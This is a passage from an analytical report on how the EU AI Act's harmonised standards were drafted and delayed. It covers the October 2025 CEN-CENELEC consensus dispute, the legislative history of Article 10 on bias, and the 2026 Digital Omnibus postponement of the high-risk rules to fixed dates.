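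By February 2026 the European Commission was considering guidance for companies instead of common specifications. Writing common specifications would have required much of the same scarce expertise as writing the standards, which makes the Commission's threat to do so less credible. The threat may still encourage compromise on the committee, especially among companies that prefer a standard they helped to write.

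### The consensus dispute of October 2025

The standards were already late when the dispute began. The original request set a deadline of April 2025, although CEN-CENELEC and press reports referred to August 2025. In spring 2025, CEN-CENELEC said the work would continue into 2026. Slides presented to the Council of the EU gave August 2026 as the new deadline but projected delivery in the third or fourth quarter, so the new date already looked doubtful.

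Smith gives several reasons for the delay. The standards were complex and the standards bodies had limited resources. JTC 21 was one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, which slowed consensus. The Commission had also asked for standards in areas with no established state of the art. The argument over ISO/IEC 42001 caused further delay, and at the end of 2025 the experts on risk management were still working through more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions.

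Delays are common in EU standardisation. The revision of the European cement standard has taken more than a decade. Before the EU had harmonised standards for certain cybersecurity rules on radio equipment, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an outside assessment.

The Commission mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise. If that was the main problem, JTC 21 needed more experts. The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their committees, instead chose a smaller group, which might help if the problem was difficulty reaching agreement.

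On 30 September 2025 the boards stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the requested standards had been through public enquiry. At their meeting of 14 to 16 October, they allowed the AI standards to skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry vote. They also asked for a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 to finalise six of the most delayed drafts, which the working groups would then receive "for information and final comments".

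Normally a working group has to reach consensus on a draft before it goes to enquiry. Now the group's members could comment on the small group's text, but CEN-CENELEC's announcement did not say they had to agree to it. Without a formal vote, objections raised in the enquiry could also be left until the next edition. An equality body that objected to a weak test for bias could therefore lose two chances to change it, and companies could start using the test in the meantime.

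The choice of drafts made the measures more sensitive. According to the law firm CMS, the fast-tracked drafts mainly concerned trustworthiness, datasets and bias. These subjects involve many of the hardest value choices in the AI Act.

On 23 October the leaders of several AI standards projects asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus process. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports that they objected to giving the drafts to hand-picked experts, arguing that this broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. Because these leaders were in charge of the drafting, critics of the measures could no longer be dismissed as outsiders who did not understand standards.

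CEN-CENELEC published a defence of the measures the same day. It called them exceptional and temporary, and said it had adopted them after consulting its institutional partners and the four EU-funded stakeholder organisations. The group would consist of people already doing the work, every draft would go back to its working group, and the public enquiry would remain open to everyone. CEN-CENELEC also had to consider the companies waiting for the standards, which would face more uncertainty and higher costs without them.

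CEN-CENELEC was right that it had not closed the process, and CMS describes it as relying on existing rules to shorten the procedure. But consulting the stakeholder organisations does not mean that they agreed. The project leaders' complaint was strongest on this point, because the right to comment on a text gives an organisation less power than the right to withhold consensus.

Hennessy and Mügge write that the measures would amount to exceptional interference if the boards adopted them under pressure from the Commission. There is now better evidence of pressure. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had "urged" CEN and CENELEC to deal with the delays, and in November its officials told JTC 21 they supported the boards' decisions. These statements do not show that the Commission proposed the small group, and the boards could have responded in other ways.

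### What happened to the group and the drafts

According to the November 2025 issue of ETUC's newsletter, the chair of JTC 21 worked with the convenors and project leaders on an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account. The December issue reported that the working groups and their editors were still drafting, under a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments, and did not mention a separate group. It is unclear whether the small group ever finished the six drafts or was merged into the ordinary work under the plan.

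The new calendar soon slipped too. By early December 2026 the main drafts had reached these stages:

| Subject | Plan at the end of 2025 | Later progress |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management, EN 18286 | Enquiry until 22 January 2026 | Published in July 2026 and cited in October |
| Risk management, prEN 18228 | Complete draft by mid-December | Enquiry opened in May 2026 |
| Logging, prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry from 23 January 2026 | Enquiry opened in May 2026 |
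| Cybersecurity, prEN 18282 | Resolve comments by the end of January 2026 | Enquiry opened in May 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2 | Enquiry from 11 February 2026 | Not cited |
| Conformity assessment | Enquiry by February 2026 | Not cited |
| Datasets and bias | Working drafts by early 2026 | Enquiries expected in September 2026; not cited |

The Finnish standards body, SFS (2026), took comments on the risk management draft from 10 May to 9 July. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives a German comment period of 11 September to 11 November. The later German dates were probably due to translation, because DIN had also published the quality management draft after the European enquiry closed.

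The scope of one draft had apparently narrowed. Part 1 of the trustworthiness framework was supposed to cover logging, transparency and human oversight, but the title of the enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), mentions only logging. Human oversight is much more contentious than log formats, so separating the subjects may have let the logging standard go ahead.

According to its catalogue entry, the enquiry on the cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), was due in August 2025 but began on 7 May 2026. The entry gives a publication date of January 2027, which would miss the boards' target of making the standards available by the end of 2026.

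Only EN 18286 had been cited, and the October measures contributed little to it. The working group agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October, the day the boards' meeting began, and the text still went to a formal vote. The measures may have prevented longer delays to the other drafts, but those drafts were still late. The legislature has meanwhile postponed the high-risk rules to fixed dates, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates do not depend on when the standards appear.

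On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation. It would set binding deadlines and cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026). The Commission could also turn to other standards organisations when a need is urgent or highly specialised, as The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports. The proposal would clarify when the Commission may use common specifications and add requirements on transparency and participation.

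If the Parliament and the Council adopt the proposal, the authority of CEN and CENELEC will be easier to revoke in practice, because the Commission will be able to send the work elsewhere. Their committees could become both more accountable to the public and more dependent on the Commission.

### International standards and the reaction abroad

CEN cooperates with ISO under the Vienna Agreement, and CENELEC with IEC under the Frankfurt Agreement. These agreements let the European and international bodies develop a standard together and vote on it at the same time (parallel development). CEN and CENELEC can also adopt a finished international standard, with or without changes. Otherwise, European committees write their own "home-grown" standard, such as EN 18286.

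The international committee on AI, SC 42, has 51 participating members, including the national bodies of the United States and China. By November 2025 it had published or started 82 standards, about 20 of which overlapped with JTC 21's programme. SC 42 took the lead on one of these, a standard on logging.

A company that sells recruitment software worldwide needs only one set of tests and records if its markets share a standard. World Trade Organization rules require governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective. The EU can argue that ISO/IEC 42001 was inappropriate because it does not define risk as the AI Act does. Harmonised standards are also formally voluntary, which makes them harder to challenge as technical regulations.

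Soon after the October measures, SC 42 paused parallel development with the Europeans. The American Center for Cybersecurity Policy blamed the EU in an article by the standards specialist Peter Brown. He argued that standards bodies should not be at the "beck and call of regulators", and that a standard written only to implement one region's law, without open consensus, could become a trade barrier. He also warned that China would sometimes like to use the EU's arguments to defend its own national standards.

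Brown's claim that CEN and CENELEC had abandoned consensus goes too far, since the working groups could still comment on the drafts and the national bodies still had to approve them. His better point is that European national bodies vote on both international and European standards, while the American and Chinese bodies have no vote in JTC 21. When JTC 21 writes its own text, American and Chinese companies may have to follow a standard that their national bodies could not vote on. Companies with a European subsidiary can still send experts through it, but smaller companies and the two governments have less influence.

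Foreign critics also see Europe's own standards as geopolitical because rules are among the few forms of power the EU has over AI. Hennessy and Mügge cite a 2025 count of 435 large AI models from the United States and 30 from the EU. A standard that companies follow to sell in Europe can influence products made elsewhere. The Commission encourages this interpretation. Presenting the standardisation proposal in October 2026, Commissioner Stéphane Séjourné said that Europe must keep setting standards instead of following those designed elsewhere, according to Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană propune modernizarea standardizării europene, piatră de temelie a pieței unice*.

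Geopolitics does not explain every European standard. Even after JTC 21 had written its own quality management standard, European bodies put ISO/IEC 42001 out to enquiry for adoption as a separate European standard. This would be an odd choice if they mainly wanted to keep international standards out. Developing standards in Europe also gives some European groups a better chance to take part. ISO and IEC committees have rejected requests to join from trade unions, environmental groups and small businesses, but these groups have a right to participate in CEN and CENELEC.

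### Enforcing the law or making policy?

The Commission's defenders can argue that its steering keeps politics out of standards committees. If a committee replaced the AI Act's meaning of risk with risk to a company's objectives, it would reverse a decision by elected politicians, and a Commission official who objected would be enforcing that decision. Without such officials, companies that lost an argument in Parliament could reopen it in a working group, where few of their opponents would be present.

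Some of the evidence fits this view. The February 2025 review used criteria that CEN and CENELEC had agreed to, and most of the problems it found seem to be about drafting. A Commission policymaker told Hennessy and Mügge that people win arguments in standard-setting by knowing the substance, not through political pressure. The policymaker had an interest in saying so, but experts who work by consensus can resist an official whose argument is bad.

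In the opposite case, the Act does not settle the question. Suppose a draft standard allowed the error rates of recruitment software to differ by ten percentage points between men and women, and a Commission official said this was too much. Since the Act contains no figure, the official would be making a policy choice. The experts would find it hard to refuse because the Commission decides whether to cite the standard.

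Even a request for more technical detail can have political effects, because a detailed clause may settle a choice that a vague one would leave to each provider, such as whether to equalise error rates or precision. Pressure for speed also favours participants who are satisfied with the existing draft over those who object to it.

Each interpretation is right about some clauses. The Commission was enforcing the law when it insisted on the Act's meaning of risk, but it would be making policy if it told the committee how large a difference in error rates was "appropriate". Its written comments on the drafts would show how often it did each. Unlike the committee's minutes, these comments are the Commission's own documents, so it could not refuse a request for them by saying it does not hold them.

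An official's policy choice does not by itself politicise a standard, as political scientists use the term. If the official and the experts settle the error rate in a confidential meeting, the public sees no dispute and no new groups join in. The October measures came closer to politicisation, because project leaders protested in public, and standards bodies and commentators abroad took sides. But much of the argument took place in specialist media, and it was mostly about procedure and trade. Few people outside JTC 21 would have learned from it what the experts disagreed about in the drafts on bias.

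The Commission's influence therefore undermines the idea that the committee is a self-contained expert forum, but does not make its disputes much more public. It can also obscure who is responsible. If the bias standard is weak, the Commission can say that CEN and CENELEC are responsible for the technical content, while the experts can reply that officials reviewed their drafts and pressed them to finish.

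## Conflict over the same requirements in the legislature

Responsibility is easier to trace in the legislature than in a standards committee. The AI Act has gone through the legislature twice, from 2021 to 2024 and again in 2025 and 2026. Both rounds show how much elected politicians argued over the requirements they left JTC 21 to spell out.

### What politicians fought over from 2021 to 2024

The most contentious issue in the Act was remote biometric identification, which includes scanning the faces of passers-by and comparing them with a database. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 would have banned the police from doing this live in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding a missing child or preventing a terrorist attack. In June 2023 Parliament voted to remove the exceptions. Governments insisted on them in the final negotiations, and the Act allows live use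 for a short list of purposes, normally only after a judge or an independent authority has approved it.

Legislators also argued about which systems should count as high-risk. The Commission's proposal classed every system used for a listed purpose as high-risk. Parliament and Council wanted to exempt systems that posed little danger. In September 2023 more than 100 civil society organisations called this a loophole, because companies would decide whether their own systems qualified. The final Act kept an exemption but denied it to systems that profile people. Parliament got systems meant to influence voters added to the list, but not the recommendation systems of the largest social media platforms.

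Foundation models, the large models behind chatbots, became a major issue after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They led to the dispute in which France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules.

Shortly before the trilogues began, the Brussels think tank CEPS wrote in *With the AI Act, we need to mind the standards gap* (2023) that standards for the Act "rarely make the headlines". CEPS found that Parliament and Council had left the standards mechanism largely untouched, and it expected the mechanism to remain uncontroversial in the trilogues. But it thought the standards bodies themselves might cause controversy because they were secretive and dominated by industry.

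The lack of attention is easy to understand. Politicians could tell voters that they had stopped the police from scanning faces at a demonstration, but they had nothing comparable to say about harmonised standards, which nobody had written yet. The list of high-risk uses also determined which companies the Act covered at all, so companies had good reason to fight about the list first.

### Amendments on standards and participation

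The Commission's original article on harmonised standards contained little more than the presumption of conformity, and Parliament and Council both added to it. Members of Parliament submitted more than 3,000 amendments to the Act as a whole, so the table covers only the main proposals on standards that reached an institution's official position.

| Proposal | Supported by | Result in the 2024 Act |
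|---|---|---|
| People drafting standards must ensure a balanced representation of interests | Parliament | Weakened: they must "seek" to improve participation |
| Standards bodies must show their best efforts to meet certain objectives, including broad participation | Council | Kept, but no longer covers participation |
| The Commission must consult a forum of companies, civil society and academics before requesting standards | Parliament | Kept |
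| Drafters must take account of a list of ethical principles | Parliament | Reduced to encouragement in a recital |
| The Commission may write common specifications only if the standards bodies fail to deliver | Both | Kept |

Parliament and Council changed the balance of power most by limiting the Commission's ability to adopt common specifications. The Commission had proposed that it could adopt them whenever it considered the standards insufficient. The restriction gave CEN and CENELEC a stronger claim to write the rules first. Neither Parliament nor Council proposed giving elected politicians a vote on the standards.

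The amendments on participation also came late. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, about three weeks after the Commission adopted its first request to CEN and CENELEC, and two years after JTC 21 was created.

### Article 10 in the legislature

Article 10, on data governance and bias, offers the most direct comparison between the two forums, because the legislature rewrote it several times before JTC 21 had to turn it into a standard. The main versions were:

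| Version | Quality of the data | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete" | Examine the data for possible biases |
| Council, 2022 | Free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible" | Look for biases likely to affect health and safety or cause unlawful discrimination |
| Parliament, 2023 | "appropriately vetted for errors" and as complete as possible | Also look for harm to fundamental rights, and act against biases |
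| Final Act, 2024 | "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete | Close to Parliament's version |

Technology companies had objected that no large dataset is free of errors. Both institutions accepted this and weakened the requirement. But they strengthened the duty to deal with bias. The Commission had asked providers only to examine their data, whereas the final text also requires them to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they find.

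Parliament also added a reference to feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. For example, software may send more police to a district with many recorded crimes. The officers then record more crimes there, and the software uses the new records as evidence for sending police to that district. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights had simulated this effect in a report published in December 2022, six months before Parliament's vote.

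The public record does not show every reason for the final wording, because the negotiators merged the texts in trilogues. But it does show that "to the best extent possible" came from the Council and that the duty to act against bias came from Parliament.

Neither institution proposed a measure of fairness or a maximum gap between groups, which is the most important omission in all four versions. Members of Parliament could vote for "appropriate measures" against bias without deciding whether recruitment software should have equal error rates or equal precision. They disagreed about how strict the duty should be and left the choice of fairness measure to others.

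### Article 10 in JTC 21

Much less is known about what happened to Article 10 once it reached the committee.

| | Legislature | JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Who spoke | Named politicians and governments, and lobby groups that published their demands | Experts whose affiliations CEN and CENELEC do not publish |
| In what terms | Rights, feasibility and data protection | Mainly proposed wording for clauses; interviews also mention arguments about rights |
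| What outsiders can read | Successive texts, amendments and voting results | Project titles and progress; a full draft only at public enquiry |
| What changed | The data quality duty became weaker and the bias duty stronger | Unknown, apart from the work programme and schedule |

The committee's early publications and researchers' interviews with drafters do not show whether anyone proposed a limit on the difference in error rates, who opposed it, or what reasons they gave. The public enquiries on data quality and bias can show what the drafters chose but not who asked for it.

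The comparison is therefore too limited to show that JTC 21 muted an argument that Parliament would have had in public. The legislature could have argued about fairness measures but did not. A committee that has to write a test cannot avoid the question as easily, although it can leave the choice to providers. Delegation may have created a new dispute inside the committee as well as moving an old one there.

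### Sensitive data and the word "strictly"

The part of Article 10 on using sensitive personal data to detect bias returned to the legislature in November 2025, when the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. To find out whether recruitment software rejects disabled applicants more often than others, a provider needs to know which applicants are disabled. Data protection law normally restricts the use of this information. The 2024 Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use it when "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards such as deleting the data afterwards.

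The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would relax the condition for using sensitive personal data to look for discrimination, so that the use need only be "necessary". It would also extend the permission to companies and authorities that use high-risk systems, and to other AI systems and models. More organisations could then check for discrimination, but more of them would also handle information about health, ethnicity or religion.

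By February 2026 the Council's draft had restored the stricter wording in a recital. Finland supported the draft, while Sweden suggested changes. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reported in May that negotiators had agreed to reinstate strict necessity. The final law kept both the wider permission and the stricter condition, and it states that the permission does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

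Anyone can trace this word from the proposal to the final law and see which governments commented on it, but outsiders cannot do the same for a draft clause in JTC 21.

### How late standards became a political issue

The dispute over the start date began before the Commission proposed to change it. In June 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause and complained that the Act would apply before common standards existed. In July companies including some of Europe's largest asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesperson replied that there would be no pause. In September Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, said the EU should pause the high-risk rules until it better understood their drawbacks.

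Kristersson made his demand because the standards were not ready, so completing them would resolve his complaint, whereas Draghi had doubts about the rules themselves.

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules. Under the original Article 113, they were to apply from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. Some summaries wrongly give 2026 for both.

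| | 2024 Act | Commission proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | Six months after a Commission decision, but no later than 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the decision, but no later than 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

The decision would have confirmed that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available, which could include harmonised standards, common specifications and the Commission's own guidelines. *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), a commentary by the law firm William Fry, pointed out that nobody knew when the standards or the decision would arrive, or whether the Omnibus would pass. It advised companies to keep preparing.

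The European Commission described its amendments as "technical in nature" and did not prepare a full impact assessment. It said the amendments would help implement rules that politicians had already agreed, and that there were no alternative policy options it could usefully compare. It estimated that the whole package could save between €297 million and €433 million. This depoliticising language did not keep the proposal out of politics, because elected politicians had to take a public position on whether to postpone protections they had adopted less than two years earlier.

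### Why lawmakers chose fixed dates

Parliament and the Council both rejected the conditional date. The best record of governments' reasons is the Council of the European Union's *(Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), which contains comments from 21 member states on a draft in February. The Council circulated it to a restricted group, but it is now on the Council's website, with each comment under the country's name.

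Germany agreed in principle that companies needed the standards first, but thought a flexible date would add complexity and prolong uncertainty. It preferred a fixed 12-month extension for both groups of systems. If the others insisted on a flexible date, Germany wanted clear criteria for judging whether the support was adequate, and a stronger role for member states in deciding this. Ireland called fixed extensions essential for legal certainty. Estonia also wanted clear dates, with the standards and guidelines ready early enough for companies and public bodies to adapt.

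Austria proposed instead that the rules apply in August 2026 as planned, but that authorities not be able to impose penalties until later. In the meantime, authorities could advise companies or order them to correct problems. This would have protected people sooner, but companies would have had to comply without the standards and might have faced private lawsuits.

The Council agreed its position on 13 March, favouring fixed deadlines (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Parliament's committees also favoured fixed deadlines and approved their position by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions (European Parliament, *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*). The full Parliament followed on 26 March, citing predictability and legal certainty as its reasons for fixed dates (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Artificial Intelligence Act*).

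**What a conditional date would have done.** For the listed uses, the Commission's proposal amounted to this rule:

start date = the earlier of (decision date + 6 months) and 2 December 2027

If the Commission had issued its decision on 1 March 2027, the rules for recruitment software would have applied from 1 September. If an argument in JTC 21 had delayed the decision by two months, the rules would have applied from 1 November. Delaying the decision beyond 2 June would not have postponed the rules any further, because the final deadline would have come first.

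Within these limits, a private committee's timetable could have determined when a public law took effect. A company whose software would fail the new rules could have gained a month of sales by prolonging a committee dispute for that long. Someone who wanted the rules sooner would have had a reason to accept a weaker standard. The Commission could have ended the law's dependence on the committee by declaring its own guidelines adequate, but its power to do so was one reason Germany wanted clearer criteria.

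In these comments, Germany, Ireland and Estonia mainly wanted companies and authorities to be able to plan, and did not object on democratic grounds to private bodies influencing the date. Fixed dates nevertheless ended the committee's influence over when the law would apply.

The fixed dates also had a disadvantage for the people the rules protect, because the conditional date might have been earlier and could never have been later. Lawmakers gave up the chance of an earlier start in exchange for certainty. Companies must now comply on the fixed dates even if the standards are late again, and Legal 500 warns them not to expect another extension.

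### The May 2026 agreement

The negotiators reached a provisional deal in May 2026, less than three months before the first high-risk rules were due to apply. Finland had opposed adding new prohibitions because they could delay the package, and Belgium had supported adding one only if it did not slow the negotiations.

The prohibition covered AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. It became one of the most visible parts of the Omnibus because, as in 2023, a ban was easier to explain to the public than a missing standard. Parliament mentioned "nudifier" apps in the headlines of its announcements, next to the delay or the simplification measures.

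Parliament's support was broad but weakened between its two votes:

| Vote | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating position, March 2026 | 569 | 45 | 23 |
| Final text, June 2026 | 423 | 57 | 174 |

The share voting in favour fell from 89% (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*) to 65% (European Parliament, *AI Act*), almost entirely because more members abstained. Both votes were on the whole package, so they do not show how many members opposed the delay itself.

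The Council adopted the law on 29 June. Pala (2026) reported in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* that lawmakers had fast-tracked it because industry and governments doubted that companies and regulators were ready. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

The final law met some of the requests governments had made in their comments. Denmark had pointed out that the draft also postponed the Commission's duty to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and the final text exempts that duty from the delay. Estonia wanted the Commission to be responsible for having support ready in time, and a recital says that it should be. Italy wanted companies that consider their systems exempt from the high-risk rules to keep summarising their reasons in the EU's database, but the final law removed this requirement. Austria did not get the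 delay in penalties it wanted.

### A technical problem or an opening for weaker rules?

The delay had a real technical cause. The Commission had not cited any harmonised standard for the Act when the Omnibus became law. Other bodies besides the committee were also behind schedule. Some governments had not set up their supervisory authorities, and the Commission had missed its February 2026 deadline for the guidelines on high-risk classification and still had not adopted them in late November. A small company trying to comply in August 2026 would have had little official help.

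The arguments in the Council also fit this explanation. Several governments that wanted a delay also asked for firm deadlines and earlier guidance, which would make little sense if they wanted to avoid the rules altogether. Companies welcomed the extra time, including banks (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*), but this does not show that they wanted weaker requirements.

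Critics saw the delay as an opening for some companies. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, cites an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that attributes 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 to business groups and 16% to non-governmental organisations. These figures show that companies had better access to officials, but not that this access caused the delay. In November 2025, more than 100 civil society groups and trade unions condemned the Commission's wider plans to simplify digital law as a historic rollback of rights.

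The critics' strongest argument is that the rules may never apply to some systems already on the market. If a company sells a high-risk system before the rules apply, Article 111 subjects that system to them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, told Soares that a hiring system launched before 2 December 2027 may stay outside the Act indefinitely. The exemption covers a type and model, so the company can keep selling the same system to new employers.

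Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of Parliament, warned that the exemption encourages companies to launch their riskiest systems early. The incentive is real, but software companies update their products often, and a significant change in design would end the exemption. How many systems escape the Act will depend on which changes authorities and courts consider significant.

The exemption dates from the 2024 Act, which applied it to high-risk systems sold before 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved that cut-off 16 months later for the listed uses and two years later for regulated products. Lawmakers could have delayed the rules but kept the old cut-off, so that systems sold during the delay would have to comply once it ended. Under the original Act, products launched between August 2026 and August 2027 would likewise have had to meet the rules from August 2027. The late standards justified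 giving companies more time, but they did not require permanently exempting more systems.

### Did lawmakers reopen the safety requirements?

The European Commission said that its proposal did not affect which systems the Act regulates or the substantive requirements for them. The claim about the requirements remained largely true, as the European Parliament and Council amended only two of Articles 8 to 15. In Article 10 they moved and widened the permission to use sensitive data, but left the duty to deal with bias unchanged. In Article 11 they let more companies use a simplified form for technical documentation. The wording on acceptable risk, human oversight, accuracy and robustness stayed the same.

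The first part did not survive the negotiations. Parliament and Council added several changes that affect which products must meet the requirements, or which law imposes them:

- AI used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.
- Machinery moves out of the Act's direct requirements. The Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.
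- For AI in other regulated products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law already protects people equally well. It can then limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 in those cases.

Each change comes with a condition meant to preserve the level of protection, so none is clear evidence of weaker safety rules. Manufacturers that had complained of overlapping laws could reasonably ask for one set of requirements. But missing standards did not make these changes necessary, which supports the critics' view that a proposal to delay the Act gave others a chance to change its scope. The Omnibus also strengthened some protections, including through the new prohibition, so deregulation does not explain the whole law.

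The debate over cybersecurity came closest to a dispute about the content of a requirement. France argued that the AI Act's measures were not enough and that AI systems should also have to meet the general security rules of the Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law. The final text instead repeats an existing rule that meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can count as compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act.

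The public dispute over the reopened law was about when the requirements would apply and to whom. Nobody used the reopening to settle what counts as "appropriate" accuracy or an acceptable difference in error rates, so the dispute does not show that the committee's disagreements about bias had moved to the legislature. Lawmakers even gave the standards bodies more work, by requiring the Commission to request further standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product safety law together.

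The ban on sexual images shows that legislators can be much more specific when they choose to be. The recitals list the body parts it covers, explain what makes an image realistic and exclude cartoons. But a company whose system was not designed to make such images can avoid the ban if it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, a term someone will have to interpret.
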